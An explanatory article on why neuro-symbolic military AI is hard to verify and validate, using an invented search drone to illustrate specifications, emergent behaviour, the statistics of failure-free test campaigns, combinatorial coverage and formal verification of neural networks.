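# Verification and validation of neuro-symbolic AI: why military systems with emergent behaviour are hard to test

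## What neuro-symbolic systems are and what verification and validation ask of them

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines two older kinds of AI in one system. The neural component is a network that learns from examples and stores what it learns as numerical weights. The symbolic component uses explicit rules, logic, plans or programs that a person can read. Stockfish, the best chess program today according to Scientific American, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves.

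Military research agencies fund such hybrids partly because neural networks are hard to check. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), for example, has a programme called Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR). Verification means checking whether a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking whether it does what its users need in its real setting. Both get harder when a system shows emergent behaviour, which is roughly behaviour of the whole that nobody saw in the parts.

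### A search drone and its two halves

In an invented example, a small army drone searches a river valley for enemy vehicles. Its neural component is a detector that takes in video and outputs the concepts "truck", "person" and "hospital", each with a position and a score between 0 and 1. Its symbolic component holds three rules. The drone must search every cell of its assigned area, stay at least 500 metres from any hospital, and send no position to the artillery until a human operator approves.

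The division of labour follows the strengths of each half. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Neural-symbolic Learning Systems*, credit neural systems with handling unstructured data such as images, and symbolic systems with interpretability and with generalising well. Nobody can write down what a camouflaged truck looks like in pixels, and nobody needs to train a network to compare a distance with 500. Yu and colleagues define the combined system as a function F that takes data x and symbols s to the correct answer y, for every pair (x, y) in a dataset D:

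F(x, s) → y

A tester will want more than this, because even if F is right on all of D, that does not show whether it will be right on a picture outside D.

Researchers disagree about which systems count as neuro-symbolic. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) allows any computer program to be the symbolic component, so its definition includes a language model that calls a database. It also includes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs for a computer to check. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of language and vision research, includes only systems with components such as solvers, logical rules or state-action schemas, and notes that researchers often misapply the term to methods without any structured symbolic framework. The drone meets both definitions. A language model that writes its own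 search plan and runs it as code meets only the wider one, and it may contain no rule that anyone could check the plan against, so a tester can learn rather little from seeing "neuro-symbolic" on a contract.

Yu and colleagues offer a more informative classification, sorting systems into three classes by which half helps the other. In *learning for reasoning*, the two parts run in series. The network either turns raw data into symbols or narrows a solver's search, and the symbolic side solves the problem. The drone belongs to this class because its network turns images into concepts, which then feed the rules that determine its action. A tester can pause the drone's software between the two parts and read the concepts.

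In *reasoning for learning*, the network solves the problem, and symbolic knowledge guides it, usually during training. The drone's builders might add a penalty to the training loss (the number that training reduces) each time the detector reports a truck in the middle of the river. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a penalty permits trade-offs and does not guarantee that future outputs will comply. After training, the knowledge is somewhere in the weights, and a tester can no longer inspect it as an explicit rule.

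In the third class, *learning-reasoning*, the neural and symbolic parts each inform the other. For example, if the detector labels an object "truck" and the object then crosses deep water, the logic changes the label to "boat", and the detector is trained on the corrected label. If this retraining continues in service, earlier tests of the detector will have been run on a version that is no longer in use.

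The computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed an older scheme in 2020. It has six types, two of which are relevant here. In Neuro|Symbolic, a neural network passes its output to a symbolic reasoner, as on the drone. In Symbolic[Neuro], a symbolic solver calls a neural network as a subroutine. Kautz puts most current autonomous vehicles and robots in this second type, without naming any. Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues compare the two schemes in *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (2024) and find Kautz's too fine-grained, because it is often unclear where an application belongs and some types have no applications yet.

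Even Yu's three classes describe how a system's parts are connected more than what the system is for, as one of Renkhoff and colleagues' examples shows. A shield is a symbolic check that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. If it comes after the network and sends nothing back, the system is learning for reasoning. If it also sends the network a signal that the action was replaced, the system is learning-reasoning. If the same shield comes before the network and limits its choice of actions, the system is reasoning for learning.

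### What a tester has to show

Verification needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Chiatti and colleagues distinguish several kinds of requirement. A safety requirement rules out a state, such as the drone being within 500 metres of a hospital. A performance requirement sets a time limit, such as searching the whole valley in 40 minutes. A reliability requirement states that the system must always reach a target from a given set of starting conditions. For example, the drone must always get home after launching from any point in the valley with a full battery.

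The safety requirement looks the simplest, and it already contains the main difficulty. Let H be the hospitals that stand in the valley, and R(t) the hospitals that the detector reports at time t. The commander wants this:

for every time t and every hospital h in H, distance(drone, h) ≥ 500 m

A programmer who works on the rules alone can prove only this:

for every time t and every hospital h in R(t), distance(drone, h) ≥ 500 m

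The second statement implies the first only if the detector reports every hospital, in the right place, whenever the drone could come within 500 metres of it. Whether it does depends on the network, the weather and the paint on a roof, so analysing the rules cannot establish it. Marra and colleagues make the more general point that a model may provably satisfy its formal specification and still fail to do what the user intended.

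Renkhoff and colleagues similarly compare verification to checking that an argument is valid, and validation to checking that it is also sound, meaning that its premises are true. In their example, "all animals are birds, all dogs are animals, therefore all dogs are birds", the reasoning is valid but the first premise is false. The equivalent on the drone would be "no hospital here, therefore fly on" when there is a hospital.

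Validity can be hard to check. In propositional logic, which deals in true-or-false statements, a truth table can always determine whether a formula is valid, but the table doubles in length with each added variable. Three variables need 8 rows and thirty need more than a billion. First-order logic, which can express statements about "every hospital", is undecidable, meaning that no general procedure works for all cases, though tools can settle many of them.

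The system's behaviour therefore depends heavily on how the detector's output is passed to the rules. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that a neural-symbolic interface must specify not only an output format but also the vocabulary of objects, the coordinate system and units, how long an observation stays valid, how the component expresses uncertainty, and what happens when it cannot give an answer. If the drone's software drops every concept that scores below 0.8, for example, the rules receive no record of a hospital that scored 0.79, and no later step can recover the detector's uncertainty. Zheng and colleagues warn that each such boundary, from sensor to perception to plan to physical action, can lose or transform information. A strong benchmark score for the detector therefore does not show that the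 whole drone behaves correctly.

They suggest writing the interface as a contract that states the assumptions under which the component should work and the properties its outputs should then have. For the drone, the assumptions might be daylight, no snow and a clean lens. The contract gives the tester something definite to try to break, though it guarantees nothing by itself. It also helps define the operating envelope, the declared set of missions and conditions for which the army approves the drone.

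Verification and validation rely on test and evaluation (T&E), the collection and judgement of data from bench runs on stored video, simulated flights and real flights over a range. Every test needs a test oracle, which is a means of deciding whether the observed behaviour was correct. A position log and a ruler are enough to check an aircraft's distance from a hospital that surveyors have mapped. To check whether there was a truck under some trees, somebody has to go and look. There may be no oracle for whether the system was right to search the eastern slope first. Pullum's *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element* draws on a 2019 questionnaire in which engineers listed the lack of an oracle among the top difficulties of machine learning.

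This problem can get worse as a system improves. Renkhoff and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself and combines a neural network with a symbolic tree search. To test its network, one would want positions labelled by human experts. But no human can beat the program, so when its choice differs from a label, nobody can tell which is wrong. Renkhoff and colleagues conclude that no current test framework fits AlphaGo Zero. A search planner that outperformed every human searcher would raise the same problem, though its compliance with the keep-out rule would still be as easy to score.

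Someone must finally decide whether to approve the drone. An assurance case sets out claims about the system, the evidence for them and the argument that connects the two. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose such a claims-based framework for the US Department of Defense. For the hospital rule, the evidence might be a proof about the rules, detector scores on several thousand roofs and the logs of a hundred flights. Whoever writes the case has to explain why these together support a claim about a valley that none of them covers, and a reviewer should question that explanation.

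### Three things called emergent behaviour

People use "emergent behaviour" in at least three ways. Sometimes it means only that a tester was surprised. Suppose a network chooses the drone's height, and its training rewarded ground covered per minute. On the test range, the drone climbs until trucks shrink to a few pixels. The tester did not expect this, but a colleague who had read the reward would have, and the behaviour comes from a single component. Pullum lists "unanticipated, emergent behavior" in the same item as the unintended consequences of algorithms, which suggests this sense. Surprise depends on the observer and can accompany emergent behaviour in the other senses too.

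In the second sense, emergent behaviour "arises out of the interactions between parts of a system" and is not easy to predict from the parts. Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, adopts this definition in a 2022 piece for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*. Suppose the drone's detector recognises hospital markings out to 600 metres, as specified. When the drone approaches an unsearched cell, the detector reports a hospital there, so the planner rules the cell out and sends the drone elsewhere. Once the drone is more than 600 metres away, the report lapses. The cell is open again and still unsearched, so the planner sends the drone back, and the cycle repeats until the battery runs down. Both the detector and the rules meet their specifications. The term "emergent behaviour", used without qualification, is best kept for this sense.

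Designers also produce collective behaviour on purpose. Twelve drones can cover a valley without any of them carrying an overall plan, if each keeps its distance from its neighbours and moves towards the ground least recently visited. Trusilo gives the natural example of an ant colony, in which thousands of ants build complex underground structures. He argues that a single drone in a swarm may become less predictable while the swarm becomes more reliable, partly because an opponent finds it harder to defend against. His argument is conceptual, and he offers no flight data for it. If he is right, a tester who scored every unexpected turn by a single drone as a failure might reject a swarm that does its job.

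The drone's shuttling differs from an ordinary bug, such as a programmer entering the keep-out distance in feet instead of metres, so that the drone passes a hospital at 152 metres. Testing the rule alone on one made-up hospital would reveal that mistake. The shuttling also differs from distribution shift, which is a mismatch between the conditions in training or testing and those in use. For example, a detector trained on summer pictures misses white tents after the first snow. Testing the detector alone on winter pictures would reveal that fault. Neither kind of test would reveal the shuttling, because it occurs only when the real detector, the real rules and the movement of the aircraft interact.

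Real incidents will be harder to trace to a single cause. Snow, for example, might shorten the detector's range and so start the shuttling in a valley where it never happened in August. The investigator would then have to explain both the shift in conditions and the interaction that produces the shuttling, and a better detector might hide the interaction without fixing it.

### Two claims about checking

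Renkhoff and colleagues conclude that symbolic parts have great potential to make neural parts easier to check, and that existing methods are "partly sufficient" for checking each independently. They add that existing methods need adjustment for some architectures, and that entirely new ones may be necessary.

Their cases differ in how far existing methods apply. The methods fit DeepProbLog best. In one of its tasks, a network reads handwritten digits and a logic program adds them up. Testers can attack the digit reader with tools that generate awkward images, and the logic reduces to propositional form, which is decidable. A system that recognises unfamiliar classes of object using a knowledge graph (a network of facts about how things relate) falls in the middle. It tolerates some noise in the graph, but with a random graph its answers are close to random guesses, and methods for checking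 its type of neural network were still scarce. As noted, none of the methods fit AlphaGo Zero.

Even the best of these cases checks the two halves separately, which would have found nothing wrong with the shuttling drone. The survey, first submitted in January 2023, is also based on other people's papers, and many of the systems it covers come from research on performance or interpretability. Alvaro Velasquez, who co-wrote it, also wrote DARPA's page on ANSR, so he was already familiar with the hope that the survey examines. None of this makes the conclusion wrong, and later work agrees with it on the unsolved half. In November 2026, Marra and colleagues still listed as a research challenge the question of when guarantees on components extend to the complete system.

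The second claim comes from Hagos and Rawat (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications*. They expect the technology to revolutionise warfare, but in a passage on explaining AI decisions they write that comprehensive testing and verification remain challenging because military AI systems are inherently complex and have a "potential for unexpected emergent behaviors". The phrase does not distinguish behaviour that is surprising from behaviour that arises through interaction. They support the claim only by citing a 2014 Air Force Research Laboratory report on autonomous systems in general, which predates AlphaGo Zero and DeepProbLog. So the sentence cannot be evidence that neuro-symbolic systems in particular behave this way.

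Official testers share the worry. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page of its test office, describes comprehensive testing as challenging for many AI components. The department's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists emergent behaviour among the areas where testing will be critical to avoid costly rework. These are judgements rather than measurements, but they carry some weight because they come from people who do the work.

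The two claims can both be true. Rules could make some faults much easier to find or exclude, while the remaining faults could still be the ones that matter in the field. It would count against the first claim if systems repeatedly failed because a concept the rules relied on was wrong, even though the proof about the rules held. The second would lose force if component tests and simulations regularly predicted how fielded systems behaved.

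### What war adds

A civilian operator of a search drone faces most of the problems above, but an army also faces an enemy. Hagos and Rawat list hacking, data manipulation and spoofing (feeding a system false signals) among the threats. Unlike snow, an enemy can deliberately exploit the system's rules. If he learns of the 500-metre rule, he can paint a red cross on a fuel depot, and the detector and the rules will then work to his advantage even though both are working correctly. Applying a failure rate from last year's trials to next year assumes that conditions will be similar, and the enemy is trying to change them.

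Orders also change, as when a hospital moves, a ceasefire line shifts or a commander extends the search area in mid-flight. Editing a rule is quicker than retraining a network, but each edit creates a combination of rules and detector that nobody has tested. The written requirements may give little help. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad or too narrow, inconsistent, subjective or untestable.

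The drone also has a radio link to artillery. Hagos and Rawat stress that autonomous weapons must tell combatants from civilians, even in poor light and confusion, and that a network trained on biased data may rely on clothing or ethnicity to do so. The drone's third rule gives a human operator a chance to catch such an error. But the operator sees the concept that the detector supplies, and may have little to go on beyond a high-confidence "truck" label on the screen. The guidebook also notes that when a system acts physically without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user towards the designer, developer and tester.

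When the consequences can be lethal, failure rates must be very low, and showing that a failure is rare takes a great many trials. Armies seldom have enough data to do this. The guidebook lists realism, availability and adequacy among the data problems. Pullum notes that there are no strong guarantees about when a dataset is large enough, and that even a large one may miss part of the space in which the system operates. A delivery company can fly the same route every day and count its failures, while an army may get only a few weeks on a range, with its own soldiers playing the enemy.

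## What statistics and combinatorics say a test campaign can show

Suppose the army gets its weeks on the range and repeatedly flies the search drone past a mock hospital, and the drone never comes within 500 metres of it. A few lines of arithmetic then give an upper limit on how often the drone breaks the rule, though the clean record doesn't show that it never will.

### The limit that a clean record sets

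Let p be the probability that the drone breaks the rule on any one mission. If missions are independent of one another, the probability of n clean missions in a row is (1 − p)^n. A large p makes a long clean run very unlikely, so the usual convention is to reject every p that would have given the run less than a 5% chance. The largest p that remains satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

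After n missions without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p is about 3/n. This follows from (1 − p)^n = 0.05, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 missions without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. At ten missions a day, the first campaign lasts ten months and the second about 820 years.

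A campaign that allows one failure must be longer. The tester must add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none, which gives (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05, and the 1-in-1,000 claim then needs about 4,740 missions. The army also has to fix the length in advance. If it plans 2,995 missions and extends to 4,740 only when the drone fails once, a drone whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

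Whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how many missions the drones fly. At that rate, a hundred drones each flying ten missions a day would together break the rule about once a day.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

On a real range, flights come in batches. Thirty flights on the same day share the weather, light, lens and position of the mock hospital, so a drone that copes with the first will probably cope with the rest. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the batch size and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same batch. For 3,000 flights in 100 batches of 30, with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.9. The campaign then gives about as much information as 770 independent flights, and the upper limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 260.

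The correction is only approximate for rare failures. It also requires a value for ρ, which the tester can't estimate from a campaign without failures because it contains no evidence about how failures cluster. The tester has to use another source, perhaps near misses. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented test practices and found that established methods assume independent trials from a stable process. They warn that correlated errors can make a result look more certain than it is, even when the estimated rate is about right. They write about AI agents, in which a small variation early in a run can affect the outcome.

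The drone must also stay the same throughout the campaign. If it breaks the rule on mission 1,800 and the engineers retrain the detector, then on a strict view the count of failure-free missions goes back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the repaired software is to run it for a long time without a failure. On the same view, an update after approval also resets the count.

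The limit also depends on how many violations the oracle detects. If it misses half of them, 2,995 missions with no recorded violation support a limit of only 1 in 500, because they limit only the rate of detectable violations. A position log will rarely fail to show a breach of the 500-metre rule, but an observer looking for trucks under trees could miss many.

The remaining premise is that the test missions resemble those in service. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases to be statistically representative of the inputs the program will receive in use, and they write that nobody could yet test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. An army has no record of the inputs its systems will receive in the next war, so it cannot draw such a sample.

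### An enemy changes the mix

In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a US Naval Postgraduate School report written for the Naval Air Warfare Development Center, Kroll and Berzins (2022) use the example of a system that looks for periscopes to explain how an average can hide the cases that matter. The available pictures show far more empty ocean than enemy periscopes, so a system could miss most periscopes and still score well overall. Simulated pictures can help fill the gap, but nobody can ensure that they match the mix of scenes in a future conflict.

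A small calculation shows how much an opponent can gain from this. The overall failure rate is a weighted average of the rates for each kind of mission:

p = w1·p1 + w2·p2 + …

Here each w is the share of missions of one kind. Suppose the drone overlooks trucks on 10% of the missions where they stand under wet camouflage nets, and never overlooks them otherwise. Wet nets appear on 1% of missions at the range, so the average failure rate there is 0.1%. If an enemy discovers the weakness and uses wet nets on half of all missions, the average rises to 5%, fifty times what the army measured, even though the drone's failure rate under wet nets is still 10%.

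One defence is to set a separate limit for each kind of mission, so that the enemy's choice of mix no longer matters. That takes 2,995 missions without a failure for each kind, and it requires a list of the kinds. Kroll and Berzins argue that no algorithm can find the right grouping from the data alone, so people who know the domain have to write the list.

### Covering combinations

The list soon becomes unmanageable. If the army describes a drone mission by 20 factors, such as light, wind, season and roof type, each with five levels, there are 5^20 or about 95 trillion combinations. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) notes that physical constraints and modelling assumptions reduce the number of conditions that really differ. Even if only one in a million combinations remained, there would still be about 95 million.

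*Blind-Spot Mass* builds on the Good–Turing estimate, a method for judging how much a sample has missed. If 240 of 3,000 flights each met a combination of conditions that no other flight met, then about 8% of further flights will probably meet a new combination. This estimate also assumes that conditions keep arising in the same proportions.

Combinatorial testing requires much less than full coverage. In its simplest form, every pair of settings must occur together in at least one flight. Twenty factors with five levels each form 190 pairs of factors, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, which makes 4,750 pairs of settings to cover. Each flight covers 190 of them, so the minimum is 25 flights, and in practice a few dozen are enough. Covering triples means covering 142,500 combinations in at least 125 flights, which is still feasible.

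This works for much conventional software because interactions between two, three or four components account for most software faults, according to evidence cited by Cody and Freeman (2023) in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*. A programmer might write a special instruction for when the battery is low and the drone is over water. If the instruction is wrong, the fault appears whenever both conditions hold, almost regardless of the other eighteen factors. The method can also catch some emergent behaviour, such as the drone's shuttling near a hospital at the edge of its detector's range. A plan that varied hospital position and visibility together would probably have found this within a few flights, if somebody had thought to list both factors.

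A neural network has no such branches. It computes "truck" or "hospital" from all the pixels together, using learned weights, and there is no general reason to expect its errors to depend on two or three conditions that a tester can name. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, add that faults in learned systems may not be reproducible, so testing each combination once may not be enough. Covering all pairs may still spread flights sensibly over conditions, but the argument for stopping at pairs comes from software that has such branches.

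### Coverage of training data

A group at Virginia Tech, whose National Security Institute works on defence problems, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has adapted the idea to learned systems. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, compare two datasets with each other instead of with the full list of possible combinations. If A is the training data and B the data from the field, their measure for combinations of t settings is

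(combinations in B that are missing from A) / (all combinations in B)

A value of 0 means the training data contained every combination met in the field, and 1 means it contained none. An army can calculate the value without access to the network, which Cody and colleagues see as an advantage because governments often buy models without the rights to inspect them.

In their main experiment, they trained a network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and tested it on images rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it belonged to a group of digits with closed loops, how dark the image was, and its region on a map where a second network had placed similar images close together. As the rotation increased, accuracy fell from 99% to 17%, and the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images rose from 0 to 28%. Among images at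 the same angle, the network also did worse on those with pairs that had not appeared in training. At 45 degrees, it was right on 18% of these images and on 49% of the others.

This answers critics who said coverage was unrelated to errors on natural images, but it is much weaker support for using coverage to approve a system. At 90 degrees, more than two-thirds of the images counted as covered, and the network got only 21% of those right. The correlation also vanished when the researchers left out the map region, a factor they had added because they knew rotation would cause errors and wanted a factor that depended on it. A tester who did not expect snow might choose twenty factors that snow barely changes, and so report excellent coverage.

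Cody and Freeman tested whether coverage would give a better warning of errors if the data were transformed so that different classes lay further apart. They used six public datasets, on subjects such as wine, rice grains and cars. The best transformation improved the warning in 10 of 18 comparisons, made no significant difference in 5, and made it worse in the 3 that involved rice. They fitted the transformations on all the data, including the test portion, which testers cannot do with data from a future battlefield. Chandrasekaran, Lanus and colleagues (2024) nevertheless see potential uses for coverage throughout the life of a learned system.

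Even good coverage does not give a failure rate. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) shows with a simple experiment that a covering set spreads its test cases almost evenly over the categories, regardless of how often each occurs in reality. A pairwise plan may give snow at dusk as many flights as a clear noon. The proportion of test flights that pass therefore does not estimate the proportion that will pass in service, so the army cannot substitute its few dozen covering flights for the 2,995 flights.

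### When the required rate is very low

Civil aviation found decades ago that counting failures has limits. Littlewood and Strigini cite its requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Even this strict limit leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years with about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

In their 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for very low failure rates by running the software and watching for failures. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, a single copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. These figures assume a constant failure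 rate, and a sound estimate would require more than one failure.

Progress in removing bugs slows because the frequent faults show up first, and the ones that remain are rare and slow to find. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six recorded repairs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found a milder slowdown in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

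Redundancy can make up for limited testing only if the redundant parts fail independently. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, the vote will fail on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

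The same mistake is easy to make with a neuro-symbolic system. If the drone's planner goes wrong on one hospital approach in 1,000 and its shield also fails on one in 1,000, both will fail together on one in a million only if their failures are independent. A shield that gets the hospital's position from the same detector as the planner will usually fail when the planner does. A shield that uses a surveyed map is more likely to fail independently, as long as the map shows the hospital's current location.

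Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, written for the RAND Corporation, applies the failure-free formula to self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, day and night. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time.

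Commercial fleets have grown a great deal since then. For 2024, figures from IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by US insurers, add up to about 39 million driverless miles for Waymo in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. At that pace, 275 million miles would take seven years. But these miles come from cars already in service, whereas Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what a developer could show before release. An army in peacetime cannot collect equivalent data, because its drones are not flying against an enemy.

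### Ways to reduce the burden

The calculations so far leave out anything the tester knew before the first flight. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which combines prior belief with test results. By their formula, if the observer starts out ignorant, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000. A hundred drones would fly those additional hours in ten hours. Prior knowledge improves the odds, but to claim an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for 1,000, the tester must in effect have believed the claim beforehand.

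A developer's track record rarely justifies such a belief. If a method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, and the observer again starts out ignorant, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten leave a one-in-twelve chance of failure. Expert analysis is not a safe substitute either. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong.

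Testing the hard cases on purpose can save far more test flights. If the wet nets occur on 1% of missions and the drone is faultless otherwise, the army can show that the overall failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 by showing that the rate under nets is below 10%. That takes 29 clean flights under nets instead of 2,995 general ones. The saving depends entirely on both assumptions, and the enemy controls how often the nets appear. Kroll and Berzins recommend deliberate fault testing for rare but severe hazards, and mention Chaos Monkey, a tool that crashes computers in a cloud system to test whether the rest keep working.

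A system that passes a stress test may still fail under easier conditions. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 20, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually lacks this kind of continuity. A detector seems to fall somewhere in between. Accuracy on the rotated digits declined steadily as the angle increased, but Kroll and Berzins stress that tiny changes to an input can change a network's answer, so success on a difficult picture does not guarantee success on an easier one.

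The most practical response may be to claim less. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms must provide any further reliability the system needs. Supporting that figure takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is realistic on a simulator. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they agree that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but say that the main doubts then shift to the test equipment and the oracle. They also reject the idea that one numerical limit applies to all software. Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful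 case, though probably not in all. Richard and colleagues think that narrow claims about military AI agents, such as good behaviour within a bounded set of missions, remain possible if the methods mature.

Testers can make narrower claims about a neuro-symbolic design because they can examine the concepts separately from the rules. For the drone, the army could prove the 500-metre calculation correct and use statistics only to estimate how often the detector misses a hospital within 600 metres. It could run thousands of approaches on stored video overnight. However, thirty clips of the same roof would not be thirty independent trials, and video shot only on clear summer days would give no evidence of how the detector performs in snow.

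## Mathematical proof about neural and neuro-symbolic components

A test flight checks one approach to one hospital, while a proof can cover every approach in some region. For example, a programmer can read a correct line of code that compares a distance with 500 metres and know that it will block every shorter distance, without testing any of the infinitely many possibilities. Programmers have long proved such facts about ordinary software. A neural network is also a program, built from additions, multiplications and a few simple functions, so in principle the same kind of proof works for it. In practice, it is hard to find a statement about a network that is precise enough to prove, and proving it can take a great deal of computing.

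### Local robustness

Nobody has a formula for "this picture shows a hospital", so researchers usually prove something weaker. Local robustness means that small changes to one particular picture do not change the network's answer. If x is the picture, f(x) the label the network gives it and ε the size of the permitted change, the property is

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x)

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, trace the interest in this property to the discovery that even the most accurate networks can lack it. The most common way to measure a change lets every pixel value move by up to ε at once. A small 32-by-32-pixel colour picture has 3,072 values. If each can go up one brightness level, go down one or stay the same, there are 3^3072 possible pictures, a number with 1,466 digits.

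Robustness means that the network gives nearby pictures the same label, even if that label is wrong. A detector that labels a picture of a hospital "barn", and does the same for every nearby picture, is robust around that picture. Verifiers therefore usually start from pictures that the network labels correctly.

Checking the property exactly is hard because the network's ReLUs, a common building block, can each be on or off. A ReLU passes positive numbers on unchanged when it is on, and replaces negative ones with zero when it is off. For any fixed combination of on and off ReLUs, the rest is linear arithmetic. But many ReLUs can switch within the region, and n of them have up to 2^n combinations.

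Probably no method can check every neural network quickly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a set of test problems that shows why. Its designer started with 3-SAT puzzles, in which the task is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition on a list is met. He turned each puzzle into a small network whose output can reach 1, on inputs that stand for true and false, only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for checking all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles fast, and nobody knows how to do that. Computer scientists call problems at least this difficult NP-hard. The label describes the worst case, though, and four tools solved all 100 puzzles in the set, which had up to 100 variables.

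### Pushing intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation is faster than exact methods but less precise. It replaces each number in the network with a range guaranteed to contain it, and computes the ranges layer by layer.

Suppose a tiny network sees only the brightness of two patches of roof, x1 and x2. It has two ReLUs and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 − h2

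The network answers "hospital" if y is above zero. A picture with x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4 gives y = 0.8. The ranges for two sizes of change are as follows.

| Quantity | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| x2 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| h1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| x1 − x2 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| h2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.8 |
| y | 0.4 to 1.2 | −0.4 to 1.6 |

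The lowest possible y is the lowest h1 minus the highest h2. With ε = 0.1 that is 0.4, so the answer is "hospital" for every picture in the region, and the proof takes only a few additions. With ε = 0.3 the range for y extends below zero, and the method is inconclusive.

The network is robust there too, since y never falls below 0.2. The method could not prove this because it combined the lowest h1, which requires x1 to be 0.3, with the highest h2, which requires x1 to be 0.9, and x1 cannot be both. Interval arithmetic does not account for h1 and h2 depending on the same input. This error can only make a range too wide. The method is therefore sound (it never proves anything false) but incomplete (it fails to prove some things that are true).

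Verifiers recover the lost precision by splitting the problem. If they divide the range of x1 into four equal strips and repeat the calculation for each, it gives a lowest y of 0.05 in every strip, which proves the property for ε = 0.3. They can also split on the second ReLU. When it is off, y equals x1 + x2 and is at least 0.4. When it is on, y equals 2·x2 and is at least 0.2. The leading tools combine such splits with linear formulas that track some of the dependence between quantities. On a hard problem, the number of splits multiplies and computing time again grows exponentially.

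### What the tools can now handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8 teams worked on 25 sets of problems. The July 2026 competition had 11 teams, 30 sets and 3,618 individual problems. DARPA's ANSR programme was among the funders of the research. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182.

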